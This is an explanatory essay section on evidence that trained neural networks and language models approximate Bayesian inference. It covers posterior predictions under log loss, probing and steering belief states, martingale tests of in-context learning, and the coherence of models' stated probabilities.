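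Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), replying to Bowers and Davis, deny that a Bayesian model's good fit to behaviour is meant as evidence that people compute optimal solutions. They say such a model helps to explain why natural selection might favour one mechanism over another. This position is easier to defend, but it means they can't use the fits to support the claim that intelligence requires explicit inference. The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev would reserve the phrase "Bayesian brain" for the realist claim that brains are actual Bayesian machines, and wrote in 2019 that there was no evidence for it.

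Rahnev's verdict is fair for the brain as a whole but somewhat harsh for perception, where at least some priors and costs seem to be separable. A sharper test would add a prior to the bar experiment by telling people that most bars are now close to 50 mm tall, with a spread equal to the error in their combined estimates. A bar that would otherwise have seemed 56 mm tall should then seem 53 mm tall, halfway between the two heights. If people made that adjustment on the first trial, and a smaller one whenever the image was clearer, their behaviour would be hard to explain without something that acts as a separate prior.

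## Evidence from trained neural networks

Artificial neural networks are easier to study than brains because researchers can read and change any number inside them. Researchers also choose the training data, so they can often calculate the exact posterior for every question. Many networks, including most language models, first learn only to predict the next item in a sequence. This training favours the answers that Bayes' rule gives, although nobody programs the rule into the networks.

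### Why training favours posterior predictions

Before each item arrives, the network assigns a probability to each possible next item. If it gave the actual next item a probability of *q*, its log loss is −log<sub>2</sub> *q* bits. That is 1 bit for a probability of 50%, 2 bits for 25%, and 0 bits for 100%. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss.

Suppose each training sequence comes from a new bent coin, and every possible bias *p* is equally common. A sequence begins with heads, heads, tails, heads. The network can't see the coin's bias, and not all sequences that begin this way continue in the same way. The share that continue with heads is

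$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^4(1-p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^3(1-p)\,dp} = \frac{1/30}{1/20} = \frac{4}{6}$$

The lower integral is the chance of these four tosses, averaged over all biases, and the upper one is the chance of the same four tosses followed by heads. If the network now predicts heads with probability *q*, its expected loss is

$$L(q) = -\tfrac{4}{6}\log_2 q - \tfrac{2}{6}\log_2(1-q)$$

which is lowest at *q* = 4/6, where it equals 0.918 bits. Predicting 3/4, the frequency of heads so far, costs 0.943 bits, and predicting 1/2 costs 1 bit. The best prediction is therefore the one that Bayes' rule gives a reasoner with a uniform prior, although the network never received a prior.

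Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, state that for any family of tasks, a network minimizes expected log loss by giving the posterior prediction, which is the average of all hypotheses' predictions weighted by their posterior probabilities. The mixture of tasks in the training data acts as the prior.

This result supports the as-if claim only within limits. It identifies the best possible predictions, but a given network may be unable to represent or learn them. It also covers only the sequences that training can produce. If the tosses come from a coin whose mint makes only nearly fair coins, the trained network will still predict a 67% chance of heads after three heads in four tosses. A network could also reach the lowest possible loss by merely counting heads and tails and applying the coin machine's formula.

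### Networks compared with an exact posterior

Researchers were comparing trained neural networks with ideal Bayesian inference well before today's language models. In 2017 Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma trained small, generic networks on tasks such as combining perceptual cues. The networks performed close to optimally even though their feedback contained no probabilities. In 2020 Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues found that networks with a memory, trained on whole families of prediction and gambling tasks, behaved much like ideal Bayesian agents. Samuel Müller and colleagues (2021) trained networks on artificial datasets drawn from a chosen prior so that they could approximate posterior predictions in a single pass, an approach called amortised inference. The same year, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed a Bayesian account of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task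 from examples in its prompt. They suggested that the model implicitly infers which hidden concept the examples share.

To rule out memorisation, Agarwal and colleagues built "Bayesian wind tunnels", tasks with a known posterior and far too many possibilities for a network to store. In one task, each sequence reveals a random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one pair at a time, and there are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> such pairings. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which processes a sequence in layers and uses a mechanism called attention to move information between positions. On 2,000 new pairings, the uncertainty in its predictions differed from the exact value by an average of 0.003 bits.

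That match is less impressive than it looks. After 17 pairs, three outputs remain, and each has a posterior probability of one third. A network can produce the same probabilities by dividing them equally among the unused outputs, without weighing any evidence.

Their hidden Markov task is harder. A hidden Markov model has a hidden state that changes at random, and at each step it emits a visible symbol whose probability depends on that state. To track the posterior over the states, a reasoner has to allow for a possible change of state, multiply by the likelihood of the new symbol, and rescale. Each sequence came from a new five-state process and began with a description of its probabilities. The network therefore had to combine probabilities it had never encountered together, which is close to the transfer tests that distinguish explicit inference from a table of answers.

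On sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training, the average error was 0.000075 bits. It rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 at 50. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this smooth increase is strong evidence of a recursive procedure that works at every position. The error at 50 symbols is small compared with the 2.3 bits of uncertainty that five equally likely states would produce, but it is almost 400 times the error at the training length. Exact filtering wouldn't deteriorate like that, so the network seems to have learned a good approximation to the procedure.

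A version trained without attention in the top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols but 1.79 bits at 50. Someone who tested only short sequences would have thought that it and the original network behaved like the same probabilistic reasoner.

A separate comparison covered four types of network: a transformer, an LSTM, Mamba and a multilayer perceptron. The transformer had not been tuned for the hidden Markov task. The LSTM, an older design, processes one item at a time and carries a memory of fixed size. Mamba also carries a memory, but how it updates the memory depends more flexibly on the input. The multilayer perceptron has neither attention nor a memory. In the recall task, the network received pairs of symbols and later had to give the partner of one of them.

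| Task | Transformer | Mamba | LSTM | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairings, error in bits | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 1.85 |
| Hidden states, error in bits | 0.049 | 0.024 | 0.411 | 0.40 |
| Recall, correct answers | 100% | 97.8% | 0.5% | Not given |

Training by log loss therefore does not guarantee posterior predictions. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to the operations that each design can learn, though they acknowledge that other training methods might narrow the gaps. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that posteriors over hidden states have also been found in recurrent networks, which include LSTMs. The LSTM's failure may therefore be due more to this task, which uses a new process in every sequence, than to a general limitation of recurrent networks.

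### Finding posteriors inside a network

Researchers examine a network's internal activity by fitting a probe, a simple formula that converts that activity into some quantity of interest. Most probes are linear, meaning they only multiply each internal number by a weight and add up the results. This restriction matters because a complicated enough probe could itself calculate the posterior from a network that had only stored the sequence.

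In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer on a hidden Markov process with three states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step, the hidden state stays the same 90% of the time and moves to each of the others 5% of the time. Each state emits its own symbol 85% of the time and each of the others 7.5%. A reasoner who starts with equal credences and sees an A assigns 85% to A's state and 7.5% to each of the others. A second A raises the credence in A's state to 97.5% and lowers the others to 1.3% each. If the second symbol is B instead, the credences become 35.5% for A's state, 59.3% for B's and 5.2% for C's.

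Shai and colleagues call each such posterior a belief state. Plotted as points in a triangle, the belief states for all possible sequences form a fractal pattern. When the researchers fitted a linear probe to the 64 numbers at the transformer's final layer, its outputs reproduced this pattern. The pattern emerged gradually during training and still appeared when they fitted the probe to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the probe couldn't have produced the pattern by itself.

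A belief state can contain more than the network needs to predict the next token. For example, a process might repeat 0, then 1, then a random digit, and an observer might start watching at any point in the cycle. If the first two digits are 0 and 1, the next is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the one after that is certainly 0. If they are 1 and 0, the next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after that has a 75% chance of being 1. An observer who remembered only the prediction for the next digit could not tell the two situations apart.

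Shai and colleagues tested this with a process that emits two random digits and then a third that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the true belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the states the probe found, while differences in next-digit predictions accounted for 31%. The probe needed activity from all the layers, because the final layer alone didn't preserve the distinctions between belief states. The network was trained only to predict the next digit, but it had kept information about later digits too.

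*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested an existing language model, Qwen3.5-9B, by giving it only a long sequence from a hidden Markov process. Linear probes recovered the belief states (posteriors over the process's hidden states) from the model's activity far better than they recovered random or shuffled ones. A probe fitted to one version of a process worked well on similar versions but poorly on dissimilar ones. This is evidence against the model using a single code for posteriors everywhere, which a general procedure for combining them would need.

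### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe can extract a posterior that has no effect on what the network does. The best way to check for an effect is to change the network's activations along the probe's directions and see whether its predictions change to match the new posterior.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this with the three-state network that Shai's group had trained. The ordinary probe decoded the belief states with a mean squared error of only 0.00009, but when they used it to move the network to a new belief state, the predictions hardly changed. They then fitted a regularised probe, with a penalty on large weights. Its decoding error was about 40 times as large, yet it steered the predictions almost exactly as intended, with about a hundredth of the ordinary probe's steering error.

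The formula for a probe's weights explains this reversal. In a suitable coordinate system, the weight on each direction of internal activity is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \text{penalty}}$$

Suppose activity along one direction has a variance of 5 and a covariance of 0.5 with the belief, while activity along a second direction has a variance of 0.00000001 and a covariance of 0.000001. Without a penalty, the probe's weights are 0.1 and 100, so it points almost entirely along the second direction. Raising the decoded belief by 0.3 then changes the activity by only 0.003, which is too little to affect the network. With a penalty of 0.0001, the weights become 0.1 and 0.01, and the same edit changes the activity along the first direction by about 3.

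The network's output therefore depends on something that carries the posterior. This is better evidence than decoding alone, but it leaves two gaps. First, the researchers edited the activity after the last layer, so they tested how the network turns a posterior into a prediction, not how it updates the posterior. Second, each belief state in this process corresponds to exactly one next-symbol prediction, so an edit to the belief can't be distinguished from an edit to the prediction. The process with 36 belief states would make a better test, because an edit there could change later predictions without changing the next one.

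Other researchers now also ask for more than decoding. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) accepts a proposed internal state only if it predicts how the network moves between states on new sequences and editing it has the specific effect expected. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which studies transformers that represent interacting agents, compares belief edits with several baselines, including unrelated edits.

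Results from larger language models are less clear. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) examined open models from six families, including Llama and DeepSeek. In the last layer, one dominant direction of activity closely tracked the uncertainty of the model's next prediction. Any network that outputs probabilities would probably have some such direction, so the correlation is weak evidence of Bayesian inference. The researchers then removed the direction from one layer of a small model, Pythia-410M. Its responses to new evidence didn't get worse in proportion, and they concluded that the direction is a readout of uncertainty and not a bottleneck in the computation. A companion paper, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), explains why training by log loss might produce this kind of structure, but the general form of the explanation rests on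 conjectures.

### The martingale test

If in-context learning is Bayesian inference, imagining future data shouldn't change a model's predictions on average, because imagined data contain no new information. After three heads in four tosses, the coin machine predicts heads with a probability of 4/6. Suppose it first imagines the fifth toss. It imagines heads two times out of three, which raises its prediction for the sixth toss to 5/7, and tails one time out of three, which lowers it to 4/7. The average is

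$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{5}{7} + \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{4}{7} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

exactly as before. Mathematicians call a sequence of predictions with this property a martingale. Every Bayesian reasoner who thinks that the order of the data is irrelevant has it.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested six language models from 2023 or earlier, including Llama 2 and GPT-4. In one experiment, a model received 50 tosses of a simulated coin and generated more. Over 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 tosses, they fell outside it more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed with short verbal records of patients' symptoms and diseases.

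Falck and colleagues conclude that these experiments falsify the claim that in-context learning is Bayesian. This is right if "Bayesian" requires a sensible prior for coin tosses, but too strong if any prior is allowed. A model that writes one word at a time assigns a probability to every possible text by multiplying its probabilities for each successive word. Those probabilities are coherent by construction, so some probabilistic reasoner always matches them. But that reasoner may have an odd prior, such as a belief that a long list of coin tosses tends to turn into a different kind of list. The tosses in the experiment were independent, so such a prior makes the model's predictions worse.

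### The probabilities that language models state

A language model can assign coherent probabilities to sequences of words and still produce contradictory claims. For example, it could produce both "the probability of rain is 60%" and "the probability of no rain is 60%", even if the probabilities it assigns to those two sentences as text are consistent.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked models to judge the probabilities of related events and checked whether the answers were consistent with the rules of probability. They often weren't, and the errors resembled human ones. When models were asked the same question repeatedly, their answers varied most for events of intermediate probability, as people's do. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the sampling account of human judgement may explain both patterns. The variation fits that account,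 because the share of heads in a small sample of coin flips varies most when the coin is fair. However, many kinds of noise on a scale from 0 to 100% would produce a similar pattern.

Models have changed a great deal since then. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current ones on the law of total probability, which says that the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities under each hypothesis, weighted by the probabilities of the hypotheses. One question asks whether a textile plant will close, given reports from several sources with different track records. The correct answers are that one source is careful with probability 25.8%, and that the plant will close with probability 11.4% if that source is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. These imply an overall probability of

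$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307.$$

The model answered each question in a separate conversation, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. A model that gave the correct partial answers but put the overall probability at 40% would have a gap of 0.41 in log odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap, in log odds | Average error against the truth, in log odds | Reasoning tokens per answer |
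|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

(A token is a word or part of a word, and reasoning tokens are those the model writes before it answers.)

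Averaged over the questions, the two most coherent models were within 2 percentage points of the law. Potash asked some questions in three wordings, which separated random variation from persistent inconsistency. Haiku, Gemini and DeepSeek had substantial persistent inconsistencies, which differed from question to question, so no fixed correction would remove them.

Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. Part of this is inevitable, because two answers that disagree can't both be right. But the most coherent model was still off by 0.34 on average, about four times its gap, so coherence did not guarantee accuracy. Some of that error comes from questions that described probabilities only in words like "usually", where the answer counted as correct depends on the numbers the question writer had in mind. The comparison between models used only 95 items and comes from a single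 preprint, so the ranking could easily change.

### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Developers can also train models directly to behave probabilistically. In 2025 Qiu and colleagues trained language models on the outputs of a Bayesian assistant, a program that infers a user's preferences from earlier choices. *Adaptive Domain Models* (2026) reports that the models then updated their beliefs better in recommendation and shopping tasks. It also notes that successful imitation is evidence only about the behaviour tested.

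*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) examines the internals of language models fine-tuned to recommend flights. Training on an ideal Bayesian's recommendations produced nearly Bayesian behaviour, but training on the options users actually preferred did not.

True answers are noisy, which probably explains why models learn more from an ideal Bayesian's recommendations. Suppose that, after the user has made one choice, there is a 60% chance that they care most about price and a 40% chance that speed matters more. The ideal Bayesian recommends the cheap flight every time, but in 40% of training examples the true answer is the fast one. The argument from log loss implies that true answers are enough, and with unlimited examples a model could learn the 60% from them. With a limited number, it learns more from the Bayesian's recommendations,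 in which the noise is already averaged out.

The model trained on the Bayesian teacher's recommendations also encoded quantities from Bayes' rule in its middle layers. It used the encoded belief "to a certain extent" when making recommendations, and transferring beliefs from one model to the other carried over part of the advantage. On this one task, then, the model did more than behave as if it were performing inference, which is good evidence that training can give a model an internal posterior that affects its recommendations. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because the teacher, which did perform explicit inference, had the task's preferences and likelihoods built in.

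### Whether coherence norms apply

Calling a model's answers incoherent is a criticism only if the model ought to be coherent. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish being irrational, or falling short of norms that apply, from being arational, or not being subject to those norms. For example, a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational.

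On one view, a language model trained only to predict text may lack beliefs, as a toaster does, even if it represents the world. The standard for a belief is truth, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false. The standard for a text predictor's internal states is how well they help predict text. If most of the training text repeats a popular myth, a state that leads the model to repeat the myth meets that standard even though the myth is false.

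They think further training can change this. When human raters reward a model for truthful answers, its developers select internal states partly for truthfulness, and those states can become beliefs that ought to be coherent. Raters reward whatever seems true to them, so one could object that this training selects for convincing the raters rather than for truth. But the same objection applies to a child whose teachers are sometimes wrong, and few people would conclude that the child has no beliefs.

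Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring a model's credence by its next-word probabilities. These might differ from the percentage the model gives when asked. A model could output "30%" when asked how likely rain is, but assign a probability of 0.8 to "yes" as the answer to "Will it rain?" Anyone applying a coherence norm must first decide which number is the credence.

Whether a model has beliefs matters less to a designer. If a hospital acts on the model's stated probabilities, inconsistent answers can cost the hospital money or harm patients either way.

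### Calculators and written reasoning

Language models can write out Bayes' rule or send the numbers to a calculator. A model that answers the disease question this way puts the 1% prevalence and the test's error rates into the formula and gets 9.2%. If the written text and the calculator count as part of the agent, this is explicit inference.

A written calculation counts as explicit inference only if the final answer depends on it. A model might have settled on 9.2% before writing the steps and never used them. Researchers could test this as they test probes, by changing the written prevalence to 10% halfway through and letting the model continue. If it then answers 52.6%, it is using the written number as a prior. If it still answers 9.2%, the inference happened outside the written steps and may not have been explicit.

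Potash's results suggest that the calculation is seldom the hard part. On the simpler questions that stated every probability, no model had an average gap above 0.055. The large gaps appeared when models had to judge a source's reliability from verbal evidence and then combine several linked claims. A calculator would not help with those judgements. The two most coherent models also wrote the least, and when a reworded question led a model to write more, its answers were no more coherent.

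A developer could force a model to obey the law of total probability by asking only for the partial answers and adding them up with a calculator, which would make the gap zero by construction. Potash found that the answer calculated this way was closer to the truth than the direct answer on only 39% to 49% of the questions, depending on the model. This explicit inference from the model's own judgements reduced the average error for just three of the seven models, by at most 0.07, and did slightly worse than the direct answer for the other four.
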